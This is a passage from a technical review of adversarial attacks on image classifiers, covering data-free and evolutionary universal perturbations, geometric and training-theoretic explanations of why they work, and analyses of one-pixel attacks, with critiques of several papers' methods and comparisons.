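*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) showed that an attacker with the network but no images can still compute a universal perturbation. Without images there are no labels to change, so the method feeds v alone into the network and tries to make every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible. These spurious responses are meant to drown out the useful ones when v is added to a photograph.

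If aᵢ(v) is the average output of layer i, the loss to minimise is

−log(a₁(v) × a₂(v) × … × a_K(v)).

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so doubling any layer's average lowers the loss by the same amount, however large that average was. The attack therefore cannot succeed by raising only one layer's average. It starts with random values for v, then repeatedly takes a gradient step and clips v to ±10.

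The fooling rates were 81.6% on VGG-F and 80.9% on CaffeNet, but only 56.4% on GoogLeNet, 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19. The perturbations changed 41.3% of labels on average when Mopuri and colleagues tested them on a network other than the one used to compute them. One of the method's two stopping rules requires images because it picks the point at which the fooling rate on a small held-out set is highest.

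A successor, GD-UAP, adds random noise to the input and measures each layer's response by its ℓ2 norm instead of its average. It also checks whether v has largely reached its limits, where further steps have little effect, and adjusts v if so. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) lists fooling rates for GD-UAP of 90.0% on VGG-16 and 87.3% on VGG-19, but only about 46% on both ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

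Lee and colleagues' own method, PSP-UAP, replaces the missing photographs with pieces of the perturbation itself. They noticed that a network can assign different labels to different parts of a universal perturbation. In one example the network labelled the whole pattern "safe", while it labelled enlarged sections "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Each update works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the current v.
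2. Cut out ten random regions and enlarge each to full size. These serve as the training images.
3. Add v to them and rotate, rescale or shuffle the results.
4. Give more weight to the training images whose predictions v has changed least.
5. Change v to increase the responses of the convolutional layers, and clip it.

PSP-UAP reached 96.3% on VGG-16 and 85.7% on ResNet-152. In the ablation tests on ResNet-152, rotating, rescaling and shuffling the training images improved results when the images came from the perturbation but worsened them when the images were plain noise.

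The formula Lee and colleagues give for step 4 cannot be quite right. It places each weight inside a logarithm, where a constant factor only adds a constant to the loss and doesn't affect the gradient. In their tests, the weights helped on most networks, so their program presumably applies them differently.

PSP-UAP also needed data before the attack began, because Lee and colleagues used ImageNet training images to choose its settings. Some of these settings differ from network to network. An attacker with no images would have to reuse the published settings or guess new ones.

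### Training a generator

Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) and NAG train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. The generator turns random numbers into a pattern the size of the image. The program keeps this pattern within the limit and adds it to a batch of training images. Training updates only the generator's weights, using gradients passed back through the classifier, so that the next pattern fools the classifier on more images.

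Liu and colleagues list published fooling rates for GAP of 83.7% on VGG-16 and 82.7% on GoogLeNet. For NAG, they list 77.6% on VGG-16, 90.4% on GoogLeNet and 87.2% on ResNet-152. Direct gradient ascent outperforms both methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and needs no second network. A generator is more useful to an attacker who wants many perturbations, because once trained it can produce a new pattern from new random numbers without another search.

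### No gradients

An attacker who sees only a network's outputs cannot easily search all 150,528 values of a perturbation. One solution is to search only patterns that a few numbers can describe. Co and colleagues did this in 2019 with procedural noise, a computer graphics technique in which a short formula draws textures such as clouds or wood grain. The attacker varies the formula's settings, adds each texture to some sample images and counts how many labels change.

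Tsuzuku and Sato used single Fourier waves in the same year. A Fourier wave is a pattern of parallel stripes with a fixed direction and spacing. A 224 × 224 image allows only about 25,000 combinations of direction and spacing, so an attacker could try them all. Both approaches may miss the best perturbation because they search only one family of patterns.

Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, search the full space with a genetic algorithm. The one-pixel attack also uses evolution, but its candidates are only five numbers long. Here each of the 50 candidates is a complete perturbation. In every generation, the program:

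1. scores each candidate by the share of 64 images that the network misclassifies, minus a penalty if the perturbation's ℓ2 norm exceeds a limit
2. selects parents by drawing small random groups of candidates and taking the best of each
3. combines two parents by taking each value from one or the other at random
4. replaces 0.5% of the values in some of the children with new random ones
5. resets some values to zero if the perturbations are still too large.

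The limit tightens over 64 generations, and the program switches to new images every four. Wang and colleagues do not carry the best candidate into the next generation, because when they did, a large perturbation from the first generation kept ranking first and blocked progress.

They computed the perturbation on GoogLeNet and tested it on three networks:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
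|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 81.1% | 58.2% |

An earlier evolutionary attack reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6%, but it took 1,408 generations and its average squared change per value was about eight times as large.

It is less clear that evolution found a particularly harmful pattern. In Wang and colleagues' illustrated example, the share of misclassified images rose from 51.6% in the first generation to 54.7% in the last. That is an increase from 33 to 35 images in a batch of 64, and the two batches contained different images. The first generation consisted of random noise, so the search mainly made the noise weaker while keeping its effect. The perturbation also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than that of GoogLeNet, the network it evolved on, as one might expect if it acts partly as general noise. A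 test with random noise of the same final size would show how much the search contributed, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

### Which method is strongest?

SGA, DM-UAP and PSP-UAP have been tested on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The table's "same network" column gives the average fooling rate on the network used to compute the perturbation, and the "other networks" column gives the average over the 20 possible transfers from one of these networks to another.

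| Method | Images | Same network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, no momentum | 10,000 | 92.8% | 56.1% |
| SGA with momentum | 10,000 | 95.9% | 63.9% |
| DM-UAP | 10,000 | 95.9% | 64.3% |
| DM-UAP | 500 | 92.3% | 59.4% |
| PSP-UAP | none | 90.0% | 70.4% |

An attacker with the target network and plenty of images can use either SGA or DM-UAP, but SGA is faster. With 500 images, DM-UAP is the better choice. Surprisingly, PSP-UAP transfers best, even though it computes its perturbation without photographs.

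That last result needs a fairer test. Lee and colleagues' figures for SGA match Liu and colleagues' to the second decimal, so Lee and colleagues presumably copied them instead of running SGA on their own copies of the networks. About 40% of PSP-UAP's advantage over SGA comes from transfers to ResNet-152. TRM-UAP, an older method that uses no images, also did unusually well on ResNet-152 in Lee and colleagues' tests. Its VGG-16 perturbation changed 61.4% of that network's labels, compared with 49.0% for SGA, although it did worse than SGA on VGG-19. Their copy of ResNet-152 may have been easier to fool than the one Liu and colleagues used.

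Reruns of the original algorithm show how much such details can matter. Its published fooling rate on ResNet-152 is 84.0%, but Liu and colleagues measured 79.4% and Zhang and colleagues only 57.4%. The gap between 84.0% and 57.4% is far larger than the differences between the best recent methods. The evolutionary results are not comparable with those in the table because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and used a penalty to limit the ℓ2 norm, with no fixed ℓ∞ limit of 10.

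The five networks are also old. The newest, ResNet-152, dates from 2015. The evidence on vision transformers is thinner and comes mostly from transfer tests. Zhang and colleagues computed DM-UAP perturbations on four transformers and tested them on the five convolutional networks, where they changed 39.5% to 54.6% of labels on average. DM-UAP beat three rival methods in each case, but the comparison leaves out the fooling rates on the transformers themselves. Ye and colleagues' perturbations, computed on convolutional networks, worked much less well on transformers than on other convolutional networks. The evolutionary attack's effect on ViT-B/16 is also a transfer result. None of these tests shows which method is strongest when the attacker has full access to a transformer.

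## Why one perturbation fools many images

A universal perturbation is much longer than the shortest perturbation that fools a single image, but much shorter than random noise that fools as many images. On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 changed the labels of 85% of the validation images, while random vectors of that length changed only 10%. They estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to change the labels of most images.

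Other fixed patterns of comparable length changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation. These included the average ImageNet image, a perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, and the sum of the perturbations made for all the images in the sample. The original algorithm also adds up steps for single images, but it takes the earlier steps into account when computing each new one.

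### Why random noise has to be so long

The estimate of 20,000 follows from geometry. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r, and let n be its unit normal, the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards it from the image. A step of length t in the direction of a unit vector u moves the image t(n·u) towards the boundary, so the image arrives when

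t = r / (n·u).

If u equals n, the step has length r. If u is a random unit vector, its squared entries add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/d, where d is the number of values in the image. If we rotate the axes so that one points along n, n·u becomes an entry of u, so (n·u)² also averages 1/d. The size of n·u is therefore typically about 1/√d, and the step must be about √d times r.

For ImageNet photographs √d is about 390, but the step needed varies widely between directions. Even if the attacker can move either way along u, half of all random directions need a step longer than 1.5√d r, and one in twenty needs more than 16√d r.

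An estimate of 20,000 implies that r is about 51 for a typical image on CaffeNet. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) report a similar figure for AlexNet in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, where DeepFool's perturbations had an average length of 64. The earlier range of 100 to 135 was based on raw photographs, whereas Jetley and colleagues first subtract the average image. This leaves a mean length of about 26,800, for which DeepFool's percentages give 51 to 72. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is thus about 30 to 40 times as long as the shortest perturbation for one image, rather than the 15 to 20 times implied by the earlier range.

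Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a more general rule in *Robustness of classifiers*. They let the attacker choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, where m = 1 is the case of random noise. The projection of n onto such a subspace has length about √(m/d), so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as r. When m is 1% of d, this factor is only 10.

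The rule also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. The boundary is more curved when only a small ball fits at its tightest spot. For random noise, their condition keeps the boundary within about r/10 of its tangent plane over the whole distance the noise has to travel. The rule gave accurate estimates for several deep networks, so their boundaries must be close to flat along most random directions.

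A perturbation v crosses a flat boundary when n·v is at least r, where n is the boundary's unit normal and r is its distance from the image. If the normals near different images were equally likely to point in any direction, regardless of r, every v of a given length would produce the same distribution of n·v, and no v would do better than random noise. But a universal perturbation needs only a tenth of the length that random noise needs, so under this flat model the normals must favour some directions over others.

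### Normals that share a small subspace

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether the normals to CaffeNet's decision boundary near different images tend to line up along certain directions. For each of many validation images, they computed the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary and divided it by its length to get the unit normal. They made these vectors the columns of a matrix N and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns line up along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

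The squared singular values of N add up to the number of images. In a two-class linear classifier, all the normals lie along one line, so one singular value is large and the rest are zero. If all the normals were perpendicular to one another, every singular value would be 1. The singular values for CaffeNet fell quickly, while those for a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

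The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of images not used to compute N, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The shared subspace also helps explain why a universal perturbation computed from a few hundred images works on new ones, since a small sample can reveal most of the important directions.

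A rough calculation with flat boundaries comes close to the 38%. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace typically moves an image 2,000/√100 = 200 units along any boundary normal that lies in the subspace, either towards the boundary or away from it. If the boundary is 51 units away, about 40% of such vectors move the image across it. The close match is partly luck, because the normals lie only partly in the subspace and an image can also cross other boundaries.

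In this simple calculation, a random vector can't fool more than half of the images on average, because it is as likely to move an image away from the boundary as towards it. The original algorithm reaches 85% by choosing a specific direction instead of a random one, but that doesn't explain why there is a direction in which 85% of the images leave their regions.

### Flat boundaries and universal directions

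Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues formalized the subspace explanation as a theorem in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) and proved a second theorem for curved boundaries. The work appeared at a conference in 2018 as "Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations: a geometric perspective".

Let r(x) be the shortest perturbation that takes image x to the boundary. To keep the formulas short, the theorems measure distances in units of its length, so r(x) always has length 1. The theorem for flat boundaries makes two assumptions about almost all images:

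1. Within a distance ρ of the image, adding or subtracting a vector v changes the label whenever |r(x)·v| ≥ 1.
2. The projection of r(x) onto one fixed subspace S of m dimensions has a length of at least 1 − ε.

If the first assumption holds up to the distance

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ε)), with e ≈ 2.718,

then there is a vector v no longer than ρ such that either x + v or x − v gets a new label for at least a share 1 − δ of the images.

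The proof uses a vector v drawn at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. For any one image x, the chance that v is too nearly perpendicular to r(x) to reach the boundary is at most δ. The share of images whose labels change, averaged over all such v, is therefore at least 1 − δ, so at least one v must change the labels of at least that share.

With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0, the bound is 8.2√m, which is 82 for m = 100 and about 3,200 for the whole space of ImageNet photographs. A universal perturbation on CaffeNet is only 30 to 40 units long on this scale, so the bound is loose, but it shows that the required length grows with √m instead of √d.

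The theorem proves that a universal direction v exists, which is weaker than proving that a universal perturbation exists, because some images may need v added and others may need it subtracted. An attacker who doesn't know which an image needs has to pick one. In a linear classifier with two equally common classes, adding v can push only one class across the boundary, so it changes at most half of the labels.

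This limit disappears with more classes, though the theorem doesn't cover that case. In a linear classifier, v adds the same amount to a given class's score for every image. If v raises one class's score more than any other, making v long enough moves every image into that class. This would fit the dominant labels that real universal perturbations produce.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give another reason why flat boundaries are only part of the explanation. The boundary normals of a linear classifier with L classes all lie in a subspace of L − 1 dimensions. The normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound is too large to explain perturbations as short as those researchers find.

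### Boundaries that curve around the images

A flat slice through image space can contain an image, the nearest point on the boundary and one sideways direction. If the boundary is a straight line in this slice, an image that moves sideways never reaches it. But if the boundary bends around the image like the wall of a round room, the image will hit it whether it moves left or right. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this kind of bending positive curvature.

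In the simplest version of their model, the label changes when

κ‖v − r‖² + r·(v − r) ≥ 0,

where r is short for r(x) and κ measures the curvature. (The paper's definition has the inequality the wrong way round, but its proof uses this form.) For a sideways step of length t, the condition becomes κ(t² + 1) ≥ 1, so the label changes at t = √(1/κ − 1). With κ = 0.01, that is about 10 times the shortest distance to the boundary, in either direction.

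The theorem requires a subspace S of m dimensions in which most directions have this property. For almost every image, a random direction in S must give a slice with curvature of at least κ, with a probability of at least 1 − β. The model must also hold out to the distance

ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

Then there is a single vector v, of length at most ρ, that changes the labels of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the images when added to them.

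The proof again draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. The term 1/√κ is enough to cover the sideways distance. The other term allows for vectors that point partly away from the nearest boundary point. It shrinks as m grows because a random direction in a larger subspace is usually closer to perpendicular to r(x). Unlike in the flat theorem, there is no need to choose between v and −v, because the curvature helps equally in both directions.

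The bound on the perturbation's length is small only if the curvature κ is large enough. With δ = 0.2 and m = 100, the bound is about 31 for κ = 0.01 but 246 for κ = 0.001. These values of κ are only illustrative, but 31 is roughly the length of the perturbation for CaffeNet.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a subspace of this kind in LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They found the boundary point nearest each of 100 training images. At each point, they computed the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the difference between the two class scores and restricted it to directions along the boundary. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, the directions with the most positive curvature on average. When they kept only a few, the boundary near 1,000 validation images also curved positively along random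 directions in the resulting subspace.

Random vectors from this subspace changed the predicted labels of nearly 85% of the validation images. They were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the classifier on most images. The original algorithm had a comparable fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from a subspace built from the unit normals had lower fooling rates. This is the best evidence that the decision boundary's curvature helps explain universal perturbations, in addition to the directions of its normals.

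The researchers also plotted slices of the boundary along universal perturbations from the original algorithm, for both LeNet and CaffeNet. The boundary curved strongly around the images in these slices, although the algorithm isn't designed to find curvature. It was almost flat in slices along random directions. The √d rule for random noise can therefore hold in a network with strongly curved boundaries, because a random direction has only a tiny component in the low-dimensional subspace where the boundary curves strongly.

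A shared subspace also explains why universal perturbations vary. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an inner product with a magnitude of about 0.1, which is consistent with the values of up to 0.1 for the five GoogLeNet perturbations.

The transfer of universal perturbations between networks is also consistent with the curvature explanation. The curved subspaces of LeNet and Network in Network have some directions nearly in common, and directions computed on CaffeNet mostly showed positive curvature on VGG-16 as well. All four networks are convolutional. Transfer to vision transformers is weaker, which may mean that their decision boundaries curve in other directions, but transfer rates alone are not enough to establish this.

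The experiments support the theorem's assumptions but don't fully test them. The Hessian describes how the boundary bends at one point, but the theorem requires the boundary to stay inside the curve out to the distance ρ. The plotted slices suggest that it often does, but they show only some images. The theorem also assumes that the shared curved directions exist and doesn't explain why a trained network has them.

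### The directions a network uses to classify

Jetley and colleagues argue that these are the directions a network relies on to recognise its classes. They repeated the curvature analysis for each class. For class c, they used DeepFool to move images from other classes to the boundary with c, averaged the Hessians there and computed the eigenvectors of the average.

They then moved images along these eigenvectors and recorded the class scores. Along the most positively curved directions, the score of class c rose until it overtook all the others, whether the researchers added or subtracted the pattern. On a CIFAR-10 network, one such pattern was faint diamond-shaped striping, which caused the network to classify a deer as a frog. Along the most negatively curved directions, the network stopped classifying images as class c. Flat directions had almost no effect.

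The curves of score against distance had nearly the same shape for most images and differed mainly in height. So a given amount of the pattern changes a class score by roughly the same amount, whatever else is in the image. This explains universal perturbations more directly than the curvature theorem does, as well as why one perturbation makes the network give so many different images the same label.

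Jetley and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these directions to classify ordinary images. They chose a set of directions for each class, projected each image onto their span to remove everything else, and had the network classify the result. In many cases, a fairly small number of strongly curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, and the sign of the curvature hardly mattered. The same number of flat directions preserved much less of the accuracy.

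They projected perturbations from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the original universal algorithm onto the same subspaces. The more useful a subspace was for classification, the larger the share of each perturbation that lay in it. When they restricted DeepFool to one subspace at a time, it found short perturbations only in subspaces that preserved enough of the picture for a person to recognise the object.

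If a network classifies with the same directions that make it vulnerable, removing those directions should lower its accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. They used DeepFool to make a separate perturbation for each photograph, rather than a universal one, using the network without the resizing step.

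| Shrunk to (pixels per side) | Accuracy without attack | Fooling rate, original strength | 5 times the strength | 10 times the strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

At the original strength, resizing to 200 pixels seems to stop two thirds of the attacks while lowering accuracy by two points. But DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary, so almost any change to the perturbation can undo its effect. At ten times the strength, most of the attacks work again, even though the perturbation's norm is still only about 1.5% of the image's in the 100-pixel test. The network is also still vulnerable to a new attack that accounts for the resizing.

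The results show that accuracy and vulnerability are closely linked in trained networks. Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy. That is convincing for a fixed network with a filter in front of it, but it doesn't rule out a network with different weights that is both accurate and robust.

### What training favours

Two theorems describe settings in which such a robust network exists but gradient training leads to a vulnerable one. Both concern two-layer networks of the form

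N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where the sign of N(x) gives one of two labels, y = 1 or y = −1. Each term is the contribution of one neuron, which is active when wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) starts from a known result about training. Suppose such a network is trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using the logistic or exponential loss, and the loss becomes small enough for the network to classify every training point correctly. From then on the weights keep growing, but their proportions converge to a limit. This limit satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for the smallest weights that give yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every training point xᵢ.

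An example from the paper shows that small weights can make a network less robust. There are d training points, each with √d in a different entry and zeros elsewhere. Half have one label and half have the other. One network has a neuron for each point, with wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d, bⱼ = −1 and vⱼ = yⱼ. Each point activates only its own neuron and is √d/2 away from activating any other, so no perturbation shorter than √d/2 changes a predicted label.

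A second network has smaller weights, wⱼ = xⱼ/d, and no biases. It gives the same outputs on the training points, but each point is exactly at the activation threshold of all the other neurons. Adding 4/√d to each of the d/2 entries belonging to the negative points activates all the negative neurons slightly. Together they lower the output from 1 to −1 for every positive point. This perturbation has length 2√2 ≈ 2.8 for any d, whereas the first network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50 when d = 10,000.

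The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers every network that meets the KKT conditions, whatever its width and starting weights. It has three conditions on the data:

1. All m training points have length √d.
2. Each label belongs to at least a share c of the points.
3. The points are nearly perpendicular: m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)), where p is the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| for two different points.

Then a single vector z, a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, changes the label of every training point if we subtract it from the positive points and add it to the negative ones. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)), which is much less than √d when there are many points and both labels are common. The same z works for every network that training could reach, so it transfers between them.

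But z is a universal direction, like v in the flat theorem. The inequalities in the proof imply that adding z never lowers N(x). A fixed perturbation z or −z can therefore change the labels of only one class. If the classes are equally common, its fooling rate on the training points is 50%. The rate can be higher if one class is rare, but the bound on the perturbation's length then grows as 1/c.

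The third condition is very restrictive. For random points with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, it allows only about eight training points, and photographs resemble one another far more than random points do. A corollary relaxes the condition so that it applies only to points where yᵢN(xᵢ) is exactly 1.

Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs well beyond the conditions the proof covers. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to about 31,600 random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points had outputs close to the minimum, and adding a single vector, with its sign set by the label, changed the network's classification of all of these. The vector's length was well below √d and was almost the same in wider networks.

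Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the proof from training points to new ones. They assume the data come from k clusters, each with a single label and a mean of length √d, and that points scatter around the mean with standard deviation σ in each entry. The cluster means must be nearly perpendicular, but the training set can be much larger than d. If the training set has at least k(ln d)² points and meets some mild conditions, then with high probability training produces a network that classifies new points well. Yet one vector, again with its sign set by the label, changes the network's labels for nearly all of them. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A robust network also exists, whose labels change only under perturbations longer than √d/8.

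Frei and colleagues explain the weakness by comparing the trained network with a linear classifier. A linear classifier responds to all k cluster directions at once, so an attacker can combine a small step in each. The trained network is not linear, but it has the same sensitivity. The robust network, by contrast, responds near any given point only to the direction of that point's own cluster.

These clusters are much tidier than classes of photographs. For ten perpendicular clusters of points, each point with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, the assumptions require σ to be below about 0.017, so a typical point must differ from its cluster mean by less than 2% of the mean's length. As with the earlier theorem, the result may also hold in cases the proof doesn't cover.

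The theorems therefore prove that gradient training can produce a universal direction in a two-layer ReLU network. They do not prove that it can produce a fixed perturbation that makes the network misclassify most images of both classes. They also do not explain the curved directions in convolutional networks. Jetley and colleagues found that adding or subtracting the same pattern often pushed images into the same class, whereas in the networks that Vardi and colleagues analysed, adding z always favours the positive class and subtracting it favours the negative one.

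## Why changing one pixel can be enough

A one-pixel attack can change an image in far fewer directions than a universal perturbation can, because it alters only three of the image's thousands of values. But it can move each of those three across the full colour range.

### Slices through image space

Su and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grey image of three pixels, which can be treated as a point in three-dimensional space. Changing one pixel moves the point along one of three perpendicular lines that cross at its original position. Changing two pixels moves it within one of three planes, each containing two of the lines. A universal perturbation can move the point in any direction, but only a short distance, because its size is limited.

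Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so the lines become three-dimensional slices, and an attack on k pixels searches slices of 3k dimensions. The range of colour values limits a one-pixel change to a length of 442, although Su and colleagues say that the change within a slice can have any strength.

The rule for random subspaces in the previous section shows how little that is. A slice has three of the image's d dimensions, so the distance to a flat boundary within a random slice is about √(d/3) times the shortest distance in any direction. This factor equals the square root of the number of pixels, so it is 32 for a CIFAR-10 image and 227 for the 227 × 227 images that AlexNet takes. Jetley and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations for AlexNet had an average length of 64, so the boundary would typically be about 14,500 units away in a random slice. Changing one pixel can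 move the image only a thirty-third of that distance.

But the attacker can pick the best of 51,529 slices, and some may point much more directly at the boundary than a random one. Su and colleagues found no slice that worked for some images, but the attack often succeeded on these when it could change more pixels. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against AllConv from 68.7% to 86.5%.

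### One pixel in a linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the result of many small changes adding up in a nearly linear network. Su and colleagues suggest that this assumption "might not be necessary", because they changed how networks labeled many images by altering a single pixel in each.

Their result looks like a problem for the linear explanation, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a score is linear and all its weights have the same magnitude w. One pixel has three values, each of which can change by at most 255, so it can move the score by 765w. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε moves the score by 3,072εw. Changing one pixel can therefore move the score as much as changing every value by 765/3,072, or about 0.25 levels. On a 227 × 227 image, which has 154,587 values, the equivalent change is only 0.005 levels. Successful attacks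 changed each colour by only about half of its range on average on CIFAR-10, and by 158 levels on AlexNet, which lowers the equivalent change to 0.12–0.14 levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on AlexNet.

Such tiny changes would rarely move an image across a boundary, so equal weights cannot explain the attack's success, but the linear explanation doesn't require equal weights. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images could have weights of magnitude 1 everywhere except for the three weights of one pixel, which have magnitude 4.1. If an image scores 3,072 above the boundary, changing every value by one level in the harmful direction lowers the score by about 3,081. Changing only the sensitive pixel, by its full range, lowers the score by 3 × 255 × 4.1 ≈ 3,137. Either change moves the image across the boundary.

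Suppose changing every value in an image by ε levels would bring it to the decision boundary. In a linear model with N pixels, changing one pixel can do the same only if that pixel's weights are at least εN/255 times the average. For ε = 1, the weights must be at least 4 times the average on CIFAR-10 and 202 times on a 227 × 227 image. DeepFool's perturbations on AlexNet have an average length of 64, which implies that ε is at least 0.16 for a typical photograph, so the pixel's weights must be at least 33 times the average.

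A single pixel can therefore change the label if its weights are unusually large, if the image is unusually close to a boundary, or if the network responds to a large change in a way that a linear model does not capture. More than one of these reasons may apply to the same image. Morshed and colleagues give much the same reasons in their review, and add low image resolution, but they provide no measurements to support them.

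Su and colleagues are right that some images can change label without any accumulation across pixels. Accumulation is still needed to explain faint perturbations, which change no pixel value by much, and changing one pixel usually isn't enough on ordinary images.

### Some pixels matter much more than others

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested how much the pixel's position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on each of two networks, LeNet and a much deeper ResNet. After each successful attack, they applied the same change to one of the eight adjacent pixels and, separately, to a pixel anywhere in the image.

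| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful one-pixel attacks | 2,934 | 1,638 |
| Same change, adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change, random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The same change was seven to ten times as likely to work on a pixel next to the original as on one at a random position, so sensitivity is clustered. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable part of the network is a receptive field, the patch of the image that a neuron responds to, rather than a single pixel or neuron. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields, but the exact position still matters, since the change failed on about two thirds of the adjacent pixels.

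Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, compared two larger regions, the foreground and the background. They separated these with GrabCut, which uses colour and edges, and restricted the one-pixel search to one or the other. Both searches found pixels that changed labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but foregrounds were far more vulnerable. Several pixels in the same image could each change the label, sometimes to different wrong ones. A larger region gives the search more pixels to choose from, so a region's success rate does not directly measure how sensitive each pixel is.

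The gradients in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* are also uneven. The GRS attack uses them to compute add scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, the top 1% of pixels would receive about 2% of the draws at the attack's usual setting. Instead, they received 3% to 5% on CIFAR-10 networks and 18% to 24% on three adversarially trained convolutional networks for ImageNet. A large gradient only predicts that changing a pixel will have a large effect, so these figures don't show whether those pixels really do.

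### Following one pixel through the network

Vargas and Su also traced how a one-pixel change spreads. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, one grid of numbers per filter. Their propagation map compares these grids for the original and the altered image. If F_k is the original grid for filter k and F′_k the altered one, the map at each position is

max over k of (F_k − F′_k).

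A second version averages over the filters instead of taking the maximum. The printed formulas have no absolute value, so the first could miss places where the pixel raised a number, and increases and decreases would cancel in the second. The paper's abstract refers to absolute differences, which the program presumably used.

In a successful attack on the ResNet, the change began at one spot, grew and faded from layer to layer, and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last grid. Some differences came close to the largest value in the original grid. The design of the network makes some of this spread inevitable, though Vargas and Su found it surprising. With 3 × 3 filters, one pixel can affect 9 positions after the first layer, 25 after the second and (2L + 1)² after L layers. After 16 layers, a pixel near the centre can affect every position in a 32 × 32 grid, although the filter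 size doesn't determine how strong the effect remains.

A changed pixel could have a strong, widespread effect on the network without changing the label. Vargas and Su moved the pixels from successful attacks to positions where the attack failed. In one example, the effect had almost vanished by the last layer. In a second, it was at least as strong as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52%. In a third, the effect looked similar, but confidence in "airplane" fell only from 100% to 99%.

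The averages are consistent with these examples. Vargas and Su compared 318 successful and 682 failed attacks and found very similar average differences in every layer, so the size of the disturbance doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. A disturbance can be large without changing the features that separate the correct class from the others, just as a long step through image space can run parallel to the boundary. The successful pixels were mostly closer to the centre of the image, where the object often is.

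Vargas and Su also suggest that a successful one-pixel change draws the network's attention away from the features it would normally use. They call this the conflicting saliency hypothesis and leave testing it to later work.

### How close the images are to a boundary

The evidence that vulnerable images lie near a boundary is mostly indirect. Images from the class pairs that one pixel swaps most easily, such as cats and dogs, may lie close to a shared boundary. The higher success rates on the Kaggle images also fit this explanation, if the networks were less confident about those images.

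If the same change works at 3.1% of positions on the ResNet, as the random-pixel test suggests, then an average of about 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a vulnerable image can change its label. On LeNet, the average is about 50. A few images very close to a boundary could account for many of these pixels, but an image with dozens of them doesn't need one exceptionally large weight to be vulnerable.

Training may leave images close to boundaries. Wang and colleagues summarise an explanation that Rozsa and others call evolutionary stalling. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, that image contributes little to the loss, so training does little to move the boundary further away. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image contributes only about 0.01 when the network gives its correct class a probability of 99%.

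Closeness to a decision boundary can't be the whole explanation, however. In the dog photograph described earlier, changing a single pixel was enough to raise the probability of any given wrong class to nearly 100%. If each change had moved the image just across a boundary, the wrong class would have been only slightly more probable than "dog". These changes must therefore have had large effects on the scores.

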